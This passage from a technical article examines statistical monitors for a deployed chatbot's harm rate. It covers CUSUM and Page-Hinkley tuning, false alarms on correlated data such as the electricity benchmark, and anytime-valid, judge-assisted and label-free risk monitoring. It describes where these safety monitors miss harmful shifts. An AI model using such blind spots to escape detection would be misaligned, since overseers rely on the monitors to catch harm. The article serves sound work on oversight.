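slack = ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)) / L − p₀

threshold = h / L

The table applies these formulas to an old rate of 1 per 1,000, with h set to 19.7. The delays come from Lorden's formula, which somewhat overestimates them.

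| New harm rate to detect | Slack | Threshold | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per 1,000 | 0.00023 | 48.6 | 182,000 |
| 2 per 1,000 | 0.00044 | 28.4 | 51,000 |
| 5 per 1,000 | 0.0015 | 12.2 | 4,900 |
| 10 per 1,000 | 0.0029 | 8.5 | 1,400 |

The slack is a little less than half the rise when the rise is small. Detecting a tenfold rise takes only 1,400 labels, but detecting a 50% rise takes 130 times as many, so the operator has to decide which increases are worth the labeling.

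*PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, has a default slack of 0.005 and a default threshold of 50. On the example stream, the average step after the doubling is 0.002 − 0.001 − 0.005, or −0.004, so the total keeps sinking back to zero, just as it did before the change. Reaching 50 within 1,000 conversations would take about 56 harmful responses, but the doubled rate produces only two on average. An operator who kept the defaults could wait for years without an alarm for this change.

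At these defaults, the total tends to rise only if the harm rate exceeds 6 per 1,000. Another setting, the forgetting factor, increases the required rate further. At each update the program multiplies the previous total by 0.9999, which subtracts 0.005 when the total is near 50, as much as the slack does. The average total therefore reaches 50 only if the harm rate is above about 11 per 1,000, although chance could set off an alarm at a somewhat lower rate. An operator who took the slack and threshold from the table would still miss the doubling unless they also set the forgetting factor to 1, which turns forgetting off.

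On noisier data, the same defaults can be too sensitive. In an example from CapyMOA's documentation, a stream of random zeros and ones switches at position 999 to random whole numbers from 4 to 7. The detector raises alarms at positions 1,014 and 1,685, although the stream changed only once. How sensitive a threshold of 50 is depends on the stream, because the threshold is in the units of the data and isn't adjusted for their variance.

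### A reference that moves, or one that is wrong

The running mean causes a separate problem. After the harm rate doubles, the new labels pull the mean up and shrink the gap that the test adds up. Suppose the operator has 30,000 labels at the old rate, a month's supply at 1,000 a day, and uses the correct slack of 0.00044. The expected total rises for about 38,000 new labels, peaks near 7.7, far below the threshold of 28.4, and then declines, so the test will probably miss a permanent doubling. With a million old labels, the mean moves much more slowly, and the test raises an alarm after about 54,000 new ones.

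Neither the e^h guarantee nor the results of Lorden and Moustakides cover this version, because they all assume the distribution before the change is known. The running mean also has ADWIN's weakness as a check on a safety evaluation, since the reference follows live traffic. CUSUM avoids this weakness when p₀ is fixed at the evaluated rate. After an alarm it restarts from zero with the same p₀, so it keeps raising alarms if the harm rate stays high.

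Fixing p₀ only helps if the figure is right. Mei (2006) observes in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* that most research sets the frequency of false alarms for one given pre-change distribution. If the operator sets p₀ at 1 per 1,000 and the true rate has always been 1.5, the total in the running example drifts upward from the first day. The resulting alarms correctly suggest that the reference was too low, but they do not indicate a change in live traffic. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) develops a general method for building detectors when the pre-change distribution is only partly known, and gives conditions under which statisticians can approximate the average run length.

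For harm labels, a simpler remedy is to set p₀ at the highest old rate that is plausible given the evaluation results. The e^h guarantee then holds for every true rate up to p₀, but detection takes longer. If p₀ is 1.5 per 1,000, detecting a rate of 2 takes about 261,000 labels, five times as many as when the operator knows that the old rate was 1. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows the same effect in a more general setting, where the delay depends on how far the new distribution is from the most similar old one that the assumptions allow. A larger safety evaluation would narrow the range of plausible old rates and so shorten the delay in live use.

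### False alarms in published comparisons

In the coin-flip experiments described earlier, Pears and colleagues also ran the Page-Hinkley test and an EWMA chart. They set Page-Hinkley's slack to 0.02 and its threshold to 10 so that it would detect changes about as quickly as ADWIN. The table shows the average number of false alarms per run of 200,000 flips, with ADWIN's results for comparison.

| Coin's average | ADWIN | Page-Hinkley | EWMA chart |
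|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0 | 1,722 |
| 0.1 | 4.14 | 27 | 2,728 |
| 0.3 | 5.53 | 190 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 6.29 | 252 | 16,372 |

With identical settings, Page-Hinkley's average run length was about 7,400 flips for a coin that averaged 0.1 and about 800 for a fair coin. A fair coin has a higher variance, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for it. The comparison therefore shows how poorly a single setting transfers from one stream to another, but not how Page-Hinkley would perform with a threshold suited to each coin. Pears and colleagues expected both Page-Hinkley and the EWMA chart to do better if the tests checked for change at intervals instead of after every flip.

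The EWMA results are more surprising, because the method's designers built it to keep the false-alarm rate constant. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) objected that most detectors gave users no way to know how often false alarms would occur. They tuned one rival detector to an average run length of 600 on one artificial data set and found that the same settings gave 285 on another. Their own chart keeps a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.2, and raises an alarm when this average exceeds the long-run average by too much. As the estimated error rate changes, a formula adjusts the alarm limit to hold the average run length at the chosen value.

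Pears and colleagues chose an average run length of 1,000, which should have produced about 200 false alarms per run, but the chart raised between 550 and 16,372. An error in the published formula for the limit is a likely cause. A longer average run length requires a higher limit, but for a coin that averages 0.05, the formula gives a limit of 1.5 for a run length of 1,000 and 3.6 for a run length of 400. For a fair coin, the limit for 1,000 is negative, so the chart raises alarms almost constantly. At an average of 0.3, where the chart had its fewest false alarms, the formula correctly gives a higher limit for 1,000 than for 400. Pears and colleagues instead suggested that the simulations behind the formula might be more precise around 0.3.

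Even a corrected formula would not make this chart suitable for rare harms. Ross and colleagues fitted the formula to error rates of 0.01 and above, and even the lowest of these is ten times the harm rate in the example. The moving average also gives recent responses heavy weight, so a single harmful response lifts it to at least 0.2. The alarm limit at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be only about 0.04, even with the formula for a run length of 400. The chart would therefore raise an alarm at almost every harmful response, or about 1,000 times a day before the harm rate doubled.

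## Detectors on electricity-price data that are not independent

The simulated coin flips were independent of one another, and the calculations for ADWIN and CUSUM assumed that conversations are too. In real data, each record often depends on the ones just before it. The best-known example is a set of records from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia, on which researchers have tested drift detectors for more than twenty years. Dependence in these records causes false alarms and makes a detector that ignores the data look as good as one that uses them.

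The data set has 45,312 records, one for each half hour between 7 May 1996 and 5 December 1998, according to Ross and colleagues. Each record gives the day, the time, the demand in New South Wales and Victoria, and the scheduled transfer of power between the two states. A classifier has to predict whether the price is above its average over the previous 24 hours (labelled UP) or below it (DOWN). About 58% of the labels are DOWN.

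The data suit research on drift because consumption habits and seasons changed over the period, and the market expanded to include adjacent areas. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) counted more than 70 experiments that had used the data by the end of 2013. *AIBL* (2026), which presents a method of learning from stored examples, still uses them, but it reports no recovery times after drift because the data set does not mark when drift occurred.

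### Repeating the last label

Electricity use follows a daily routine, so the labels resemble those from the same time the day before, 48 records earlier. They resemble those from half an hour earlier even more closely. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, found that the next label is also DOWN after 87% of DOWNs and also UP after 83% of UPs.

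A rule that always repeats the last label is therefore right 85.3% of the time, without using demand, the time of day or anything else in the record. If the labels were independent, the same rule would be right only 51% of the time, and always predicting DOWN would do better. Bifet and colleagues collected the published accuracies of 16 adaptive classifiers on these data, and only six beat the rule. Bifet and Gavaldà's classifier with ADWIN scored 76.6%.

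When a detector raises an alarm, most of these classifiers discard what they have learned and start again on recent records. If accuracy then improves, researchers credit the detector with having found drift. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested that reasoning with random alarms. The classifier predicted whichever label had been more common since its last restart. It scored 58% with no alarms, when it always predicted DOWN, and 85% with an alarm after every record, when it repeated the previous record's label. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with the number of random alarms.

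Žliobaitė and colleagues repeated the test with a classifier that did use the inputs, and compared random alarms with DDM, the method by João Gama and colleagues. Frequent random alarms gave higher accuracy than DDM. To find out why, the team shuffled the data in two ways. One shuffle kept the sequence of UPs and DOWNs but mixed the records within each label, which should remove drift in the inputs. Random alarms still raised accuracy. The other shuffle put all the records in random order, and random alarms then lowered accuracy because each restart threw away useful training data.

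Alarms raised on a fixed schedule can also improve a classifier's accuracy. Bifet (2017), one of ADWIN's two inventors, showed this with a "non-change detector" in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give recent figures for such a rule, which restarts the classifier every 60 records, or 30 hours, regardless of the data. The table gives the accuracy on the electricity data for two common classifiers: naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as records arrive.

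| When the classifier restarts | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| When DDM raises an alarm | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Every 60 records | 86.3% | 86.0% |

The timer beat both detectors with naive Bayes and nearly tied with DDM on the tree. IBDD, a detector that monitors the inputs, did best with naive Bayes at 86.7%, 0.4 points above the timer.

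Naive Bayes with ADWIN did beat the timer on two streams of insect data in the same study, by 9 and 13 points. Repeating the last label scores 25% or less on those streams, so a restart doesn't easily gain accuracy from runs of identical labels. Where labels do come in long runs, a classifier with little memory benefits from them, so any alarm that shortens its memory will raise its score. Higher accuracy on such data therefore doesn't prove that an alarm coincided with a change.

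In 2012, Ross and colleagues found that their chart improved accuracy on the electricity data, but they could not tell whether it had found abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual drift. Given the experiments with random alarms, it may have found neither. Accuracy still has some use as a measure of detection. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality* (2026) reports that higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes across five kinds of classifier, but also with more false alarms.

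That tradeoff may suit someone who only wants good price predictions, since an unnecessary restart does little harm. But when a safety monitor raises an alarm, people investigate, so false alarms waste their time. A high score on the electricity data is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector for safety monitoring.

### Why correlated data cause false alarms

Detectors raise an alarm when an average moves further than chance would explain, and they usually work out the role of chance by assuming independence. The average of n independent values, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. Suppose instead that neighbouring values have a correlation of r, that values two steps apart have a correlation of r², and so on. Statisticians call this first-order correlation. For large n, the variance of the average is then approximately

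(σ²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The last fraction is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when r is zero and grows quickly as r approaches 1. A value that largely repeats the one before it adds little new information, so the average converges more slowly.

*Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (de Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) measured a dependence of 0.7 between neighbouring electricity labels. The repeat rates give the same figure, since 0.87 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.70. The inflation factor is therefore 1.7/0.3, or about 5.7, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 176 independent ones.

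Suppose a detector tracks the share of DOWN labels in windows of 1,000. If the labels were independent, the share would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a threshold of three standard errors would give a false alarm on about one check in 370. The true standard error is 3.7 points, so the same threshold is only 1.26 standard errors from the average and gives a false alarm on about one check in five. This calculation ignores the daily cycle, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the false-alarm rate on the real data.

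Most drift detectors watch a classifier's errors, not the labels. Žliobaitė and colleagues proved that the errors are usually dependent too. One exception is a classifier equally likely to be wrong about an UP and a DOWN. They added that the practical effect of this dependence seemed small, especially with 50 or more observations per test. The formula doesn't support that threshold, because with r at 0.7 the inflation rises from about 4.2 for ten observations to 5.4 for 50. The effect could still be small if the errors are much less correlated than the labels.

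Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, trained a classifier on early electricity records, froze it, and monitored how well it recognised each label. They set their detectors' thresholds on shuffled records so that 5% of runs without a change would raise a false alarm. When they instead kept each label's records in their original order, between 68% and 99% of runs without a change raised a false alarm, across the electricity data and a similar dataset of airline delays.

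Many published tests would not have revealed this problem. *CaDrift* (2026) examined three popular programs for generating artificial data streams and found no correlation over time in their output, even when the streams included drift. So a detector can do well on streams from all three programs and still fail on the electricity data.

Correlation can also make alarms rarer. A detector that checks a sliding window after every record reuses nearly all the same data each time, so its successive test results are correlated even if the records are independent. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes detectors that are set to an average run length of 1,000 but run for longer before a false alarm. Such a detector can also miss real changes more often than its operator realises.

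### Telling drift from dependence

A detector could in principle allow for correlation, but that requires separating the movement in a stream caused by correlation from the movement caused by drift, which is hard. Suppose an UP label has just appeared. If labels were independent, the chance that the next nine would all be UP would be about 1 in 2,500, and such a run would look like a change in the market. But each label actually has an 83% chance of repeating the one before it, so the chance of that run is almost 1 in 5.

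Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, argues that the usual assumption that a stream drifts but its records are independent contradicts itself. A stream might switch from an old process to a new one at an unknown time. If the latest record came from the new process, the next one will too, so the latest record carries information about the next. The records are therefore dependent for an observer who doesn't know when the switch happens, even if they are independent before and after it.

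The argument is correct if the time of the switch is random. Lorden's theory of CUSUM treats that time as fixed but unknown, and records can then be independent throughout even though their distribution changes. Read's result does not refute the guarantees in that theory, but it suggests that an analyst who finds correlation in a stream can't assume it is harmless noise, since drift may have caused it.

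Knowing that a process is stationary doesn't rule out an abrupt change in the data either. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, describe a stream that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random time. At any moment the two values are equally likely, so the process is stationary by the textbook definition, yet every stream it produces contains an abrupt change. The definition describes an average over many possible histories, but someone monitoring a market or a chatbot observes only one of them.

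Hinder and colleagues propose defining drift in dependent data as unexpected change. If a price normally rises every morning, that rise doesn't count as drift, but its disappearance does. This definition is closer to what an operator wants to know, but someone has to decide which changes to expect.

### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues take the criticism further and call drift detection "ill-posed". Nearly every detector compares an older window with a newer one. If the process keeps changing, neither window represents a single state of the world, and the result depends on where the windows begin and end.

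Their example is a stream whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Cutting it in the middle gives two halves with averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, which match neither the beginning nor the end. A cut after step 90 estimates the present well, at about 9.5, but puts the past at 4.5. Wherever the cut falls, the two averages differ by only about 5, half of the true change, so ADWIN can't recover the full change even though it tries every cut.

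The choice of periods to compare also affects the results on the electricity data. Comparing a night with the following morning would reveal a change almost every day, while comparing one whole day with the next would cancel most of the daily cycle. Both comparisons are valid, but the first tests for changes within a day and the second for changes from one day to the next.

Real data sets rarely record when the underlying process changed, so researchers usually can't check whether a detector's alarms are correct. Instead, they treat improved accuracy as evidence that the detector found drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because detecting drift may improve accuracy, but accuracy can also improve for other reasons.

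"Ill-posed" is too strong for some uses of a detector, and Gower-Winter and colleagues write that detection is not pointless and that the mathematical theory stands. They object to asking whether "drift" has occurred, without further specification, in order to decide when to retrain. An operator who asks whether the harm rate over the past week exceeds the rate in the safety evaluation has already specified both quantities to compare. The operator can also check an alarm by labelling a fresh random sample of conversations from the same week. The dilemma applies fully to a monitor that compares recent traffic with slightly less recent traffic, as ADWIN does.

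### Thresholds that allow for dependence

Resampling the data in blocks is one way to set a realistic threshold. Drawing whole blocks of consecutive records preserves most of the correlation between records, which shuffling them individually would destroy. If the blocks are long enough, the simulated streams vary about as much as real ones. Prati and de Faria used blocks of 100 electricity records, about two days, to estimate how closely a classifier's accuracy follows the mix of UPs and DOWNs. The correlation was 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.54. Blocks of 1,000 records gave wider intervals, so how certain the result appears depends on block length.

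Another approach, used by Hinder and colleagues, is to fit a model of the expected pattern in the stream, such as a trend or a regular cycle, remove that pattern, and test whether the remainder still has any structure. For a service with a weekly cycle, this amounts to comparing Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings.

When correlation is short-range, an autoregressive model can predict each value from the previous few, and the detector monitors the prediction errors. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) found that its own method could raise alarms constantly if left unadjusted, and recommends this approach when correlation is strong. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) applies the idea to a classifier's error rate and reports very few false alarms. It also reports higher accuracy than seven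 rival methods, but this is less persuasive because random alarms can also raise accuracy.

An operator can also keep the detector and correct its threshold for the measured correlation. Prati and de Faria tried this on the electricity and airline data. They simulated a real failure by scrambling the inputs that the frozen classifier relied on most. The table shows how often one of their detectors raised an alarm with and without the correction.

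| Data | Correction | Alarm with no added failure | Failure detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | 99% | 91–97% |
| Electricity | Yes | 22–25% | 9–29% |
| Airlines | No | 73–78% | 91–95% |
| Airlines | Yes | 45–51% | 60–81% |

The uncorrected detector's success on the electricity data means little, since it raises an alarm in nearly every run whether or not the failure is present. The correction removes most of the false alarms but also most of the detector's ability to detect the failure. Even this result depends on measuring the correlation over the whole data set, which a live operator could not do. When Prati and de Faria measured the correlation on only the first 600 records of each stream, the false-alarm rate stayed between 56% and 74%.

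Prati and de Faria also set thresholds on streams in their original order, with no added failure. This is the most direct remedy, because such streams contain the data's normal correlation, cycles and slow movements. It eliminated the false alarms, but the detectors almost never detected the failure when it was added. They conclude that correlation explains only part of the problem. The rest comes from real drift in the records, and a threshold high enough to prevent alarms from that drift also prevents detection of a failure of similar size.

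Calibrating on a period assumed to be quiet therefore works only if it was quiet. For a harm rate, somebody would have to label enough conversations from that period to show that the rate held steady.

### Conversations that depend on earlier ones

It is uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. Žliobaitė and colleagues expected dependence to be strong in sensor data and much weaker where each observation comes from a different person, such as visitors to a website or users of a search engine. Successive conversations on a large chatbot service also come mostly from different people.

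Xie nevertheless doubts that conversations with language models are independent, partly because people query the same system repeatedly and give feedback that may influence later responses. Xie therefore treats the use of a model as one long process in which each step consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool. Both the prompt and the response may depend on everything that came before. The proposal is theoretical, and Xie does not estimate a correlation that an operator could put into the inflation formula.

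Xie's proposed monitor follows from this description. The operator scores each completed interaction, for example for safety or reliability, and tests for a change in the distribution of that score given the past. On the electricity data, the monitor would track how often an UP follows an UP, not the overall share of UPs. A long run of UPs would be normal, but a fall in the repeat rate from 83% to 60% would be a change.

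This avoids false alarms from ordinary runs, but the monitor could fail to raise an alarm if the harm rate climbed in small steps, each predictable from the one before. As with ADWIN, the operator would still need to compare the harm rate separately with the evaluated rate, using a margin of error wide enough for these correlated data.

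## Tracking a deployed model's error rate with few labels

Much of the research on concept drift assumes that labels arrive immediately after each prediction, as Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. For example, someone who predicts electricity prices can check each prediction as soon as the market publishes the next price. But someone has to read a conversation before judging whether it was harmful, and most conversations will never be read.

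Tan and colleagues explain that without labels, a detector can find only changes that also alter the inputs. If a regulator withdraws a drug that a chatbot has been recommending, and the questions and answers stay the same, some of the answers will now be dangerous, but no statistic calculated from the text alone will change.

There is little evidence on how well monitors work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers, tool websites and company reports. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it only offline or in a controlled setting, and only nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing and included vendors' own claims. The review also distinguishes drift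 in a model's outputs, which can be observed without labels, from a loss of accuracy, which drift does not establish.

### Testing for a harmful rise

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, changed the question that a monitor answers. Most detectors test whether the data have changed. Theirs tests whether the live error rate has risen too far:

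live rate > evaluated rate + tolerance

The operator chooses the tolerance in advance. Any change, however large, counts as benign if it keeps the error rate within that tolerance. In the earlier example where a fifth of traffic moves from recipes to homework, this test should raise no alarm unless the homework prompts cause more harm.

It is risky to judge how much a change in inputs will harm a model by how unusual the inputs look to a person. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only digits that had been moved within the frame, which look almost normal, consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm at a tolerance of 10%. Blurred digits and digits with a zigzag drawn across them look badly damaged but did not do so consistently. The result was the same when they retrained the network several times.

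The test has three steps:

1. From a labelled sample, the operator calculates an upper bound, U, on the evaluated rate. The chance that the true evaluated rate is above U is at most δ₁.
2. As live labels arrive, a program keeps recalculating a lower bound, L, on the live rate. The chance that L is ever above the live rate is at most δ₂.
3. The program raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

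If both bounds are correct and the live rate is within tolerance, L cannot exceed U plus the tolerance. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has a probability of at most δ₁ + δ₂. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm could allow 2.5% for each bound.

Labels that arrive late or in batches don't change this limit, but they do delay detection. If labels take a month to arrive, the monitor can't detect a change in less than a month.

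The gap between U and the measured error rate can be large. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate with 1,000 labelled examples. That gap may be acceptable for a classifier that is wrong on one image in ten, but not for a rare harm. If an evaluation finds three harmful responses to 3,000 prompts, the measured rate is 1 per 1,000, but a standard exact bound with δ₁ at 2.5% puts U at 2.9 per 1,000. Even with a tolerance of zero, the test would then be very unlikely to detect a doubling to 2 per 1,000.

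Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version with a fixed limit, such as an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%. An operator who has promised to keep the harm rate below 2 per 1,000 can test against that number directly, without U. The limit then doesn't depend on the evaluation, so it isn't affected if the evaluation's prompts don't resemble live traffic.

### Betting against the limit

The difficult step is the second one, because L has to remain valid however often the program recalculates it. One way to construct such a bound is to imagine a gambler who believes that the harm rate is above some value m. She starts with $1. Before each label she chooses a stake, λ, and the label then changes her money as follows:

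new money = old money × (1 + λ(z − m))

Here z is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. She may use all earlier labels to choose λ, but she must keep it small enough that her money can't become negative.

If the harm rate is exactly m, the average of z − m is zero, so no betting strategy gives her an expected profit. If the rate is higher than m, a sensible strategy tends to make her money grow. Her money therefore measures the evidence that the rate exceeds m.

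When m is 1 per 1,000 and λ is about 1, a harmful response doubles her money and a harmless one costs her about a tenth of a percent. These are the same factors as in the CUSUM test for a doubling, so the logarithm of her money equals the CUSUM total without the reset at zero.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a gambler can get rich from fair bets:

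P(her money ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

With δ at 5%, the bettor's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $20. Because the bets are fair, her expected money after any fixed number of bets is still $1, whatever her stopping plan. If she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those successes alone would put her expected money above $1, because her money can never fall below zero to offset them. The limit is the same for a thousand bets or a billion, so it covers the whole stream.

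To get L, the program runs this game for every possible error rate m at once. It rules out each m for which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ, and L is the lowest m that remains. An operator can check L as often as they like, and the chance that it is ever too high stays below δ, so the procedure is an anytime-valid test.

An ordinary statistical test loses its guarantee when someone repeats it after every label, as in Li's simulations. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that dividing the permitted error among all the checks restored the guarantee but gave a much looser bound than the betting method did.

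*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to single runs of AI agents. A judge scores each step an agent takes, and a program stops the run when the scores point strongly enough to failure. The method limits the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. It needs labelled runs that resemble the live ones to set its threshold, so it assumes the similarity that a harm-rate monitor is supposed to check.

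### When the live rate moves

The betting bound assumes that the live rate is constant, though it may differ from the evaluated rate. When the rate changes over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical Bernstein bound, which is also anytime-valid and adapts to how much the labels vary. This bound applies to the running rate, which is the average harm rate since monitoring began.

This bound can also be used when conversations depend on one another. Suppose the operator waits until the end of each day and then labels a random sample of that day's conversations. Each draw has essentially the same chance of turning up a harmful response, equal to that day's share of harmful responses, however much the conversations influenced one another. The bound then covers the average of the daily shares, even if there is a burst of related conversations. An operator who labelled consecutive conversations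 would not have this assurance.

A running rate responds slowly to change because it includes all the older data. Suppose the harm rate stays at 1 per 1,000 for a year and then doubles, and the operator tolerates a rise of 0.5 per 1,000. The running rate will not pass 1.5 per 1,000 until the higher rate has lasted for another year. The test is working as designed, but it tracks the average over the whole period, and the operator probably cares about last week.

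Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. By Lorden's result, the average run length is then at least 1/δ. With one new test a day and δ at 1/365, false alarms would come at least a year apart on average. This method responds faster to recent changes but no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and the expected delay shrinks as the rise in the error rate grows.

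### Adding an automatic judge to a few human labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined a few human labels with many from an automatic judge. At each time step, people label a few randomly chosen items, and the judge labels both those items and a larger random sample. The estimated error rate for that step is

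η × (judge's rate on the large sample) + (human rate on the small sample) − η × (judge's rate on the small sample)

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. When η is 0, the estimate uses only human labels. When η is 1, it is the judge's rate corrected by the difference between the human and judge rates on the items both have labelled.

The judge from earlier examples gives a harm rate of about 6 per 1,000 when the true rate is 1. On the small sample, its rate also averages 6, while the rate from human labels averages 1. With η at one, the estimate is 6 + 1 − 6, or 1 per 1,000. The judge's expected rate is the same in both samples, so it cancels for any η and any judge, however bad. The estimate is therefore correct on average, and an anytime-valid bound can use it in place of the human labels alone.

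A good judge makes the error-rate estimate more precise. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several public benchmarks, including medical exams and tests of common sense. Another model, the judge, answered the same questions, and a disagreement between the two counted as an error. Each time step had one question with a true label and 15 without.

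From step 200, Zhang and colleagues mixed in harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The running error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 530. Using the judge therefore shortened the detection delay from about 250 steps to about 220 and required about 30 fewer true labels.

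The table shows the average step at which the alarm went off for judges of increasing strength. In the first column, η was fixed at 1. In the second, the program used the previous 60 steps to set η so that the estimate would be as precise as possible.

| Judge | Alarm with η fixed | Alarm with η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
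| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With η fixed, the weakest judge was hardly better than no judge. The strongest judge, with η adjusted, cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. In a separate test on images with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800. A method without live labels raised no alarm during the test.

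Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms by repeating the question-answering test many times without the harder questions. Once a run raised an alarm, they counted it from then on, so the share of runs with a false alarm could only grow over time. It stayed below the 15% target throughout. That supports the theory, although 15% is a high rate to allow, and the default settings in the other tests allowed 25%. Their approximate formula for a shift present from the start makes the detection delay proportional to ln(1/δ₂), so tightening δ₂ from the default of 20% to 1% would nearly triple the delay.

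Errors were also frequent in these tests. When a harm is rare, a judge's false flags can outweigh the benefit of using it. With one false flag per 200 harmless responses, human and judge disagree on about 5 conversations in 1,000, while only 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If η is fixed at one, the variance formula gives a value more than five times as high as with human labels alone. The best η is about 0.16, and it lowers the variance by only 16%. A judge with one false flag per 2,000 harmless responses would lower it by about 62%. An operator monitoring rare harms should therefore let η adjust, and should expect little help from a judge until its false flags are about as rare as the harm.

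### Monitoring with no live labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, removed live labels altogether. They train a second model to predict where the first one will make large errors. On labelled data from before release, they choose a threshold above which the second model flags an item, so that most flags are correct. They also measure how often it flags items with small errors. In live use, the program calculates a lower bound on the rate of large errors:

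share flagged − share of false flags before release − margins for chance

Monitoring then takes very few resources, and the second model doesn't have to be very accurate, since it only needs to rank most large errors above most small ones. But the bound is valid only if false flags do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues checked this condition in their experiments, where they had the true labels. It held in about half the cases, and in the others the increase was often less than 0.01, which they consider very small.

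A difference of 0.01 is small for a model with frequent errors, but it equals 10 per 1,000, ten times the harm rate in the running example. At that harm rate, even one extra false flag per 1,000 looks like a doubling. Harmless use could easily cause an increase of that size, for instance if many users began to write crime fiction.

The second model, like a safety classifier, can also make the opposite error and miss a new kind of harmful answer. The bound then underestimates the harm, so the false-alarm limit still holds, but the monitor raises no alarm.

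The largest test used US census data. For each state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averaged the errors the second model predicted, detected 1% of those shifts.

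These figures come from a more sensitive version of the test, which compares only correctly flagged errors before and after release. It can raise an alarm because errors have become easier to recognise, even if the total has stayed the same. The version that bounds all large errors had fewer false alarms but detected far fewer shifts, and found none in a data set of California house prices.

The combined method of Zhang and colleagues handles a change in the judge better. If the judge starts to flag more harmless conversations, it does so in both samples, and the new human labels correct the estimate in the same time step. The value of η comes from earlier steps and may no longer be the best one, but this only makes the estimate less precise. The correction requires a fixed grading standard and some human labels at every step. When labels arrive only at intervals, Zhang and colleagues fill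 the steps in between with a bound that uses no labels but again relies on an assumption about the judge's errors.

### Allowing for an expected change in prompts

Betting can also test whether the data have changed at all. A conformal test martingale scores how unusual each labelled item is, for example by the gap between its predicted and true values, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on high or low ranks can't expect a profit. The test raises an alarm when her money reaches 1/δ.

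Podkopaev and Ramdas found three weaknesses in this approach. When every item came from the changed distribution, the gambler made no money because each item resembled the ones before it. Even when the first 100 items came from the old distribution, the test missed a change that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points in most of 50 runs. Harmful and benign slow drifts also produced similar results.

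*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with a labelled sample from before release, so even the first live items can be compared with earlier data. It also adjusts the ranks for changes in the inputs. One example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, the method gives more weight to young adults in the earlier sample, and the new patients' scores no longer look unusual. A second martingale monitors only the inputs and starts this adjustment when they change.

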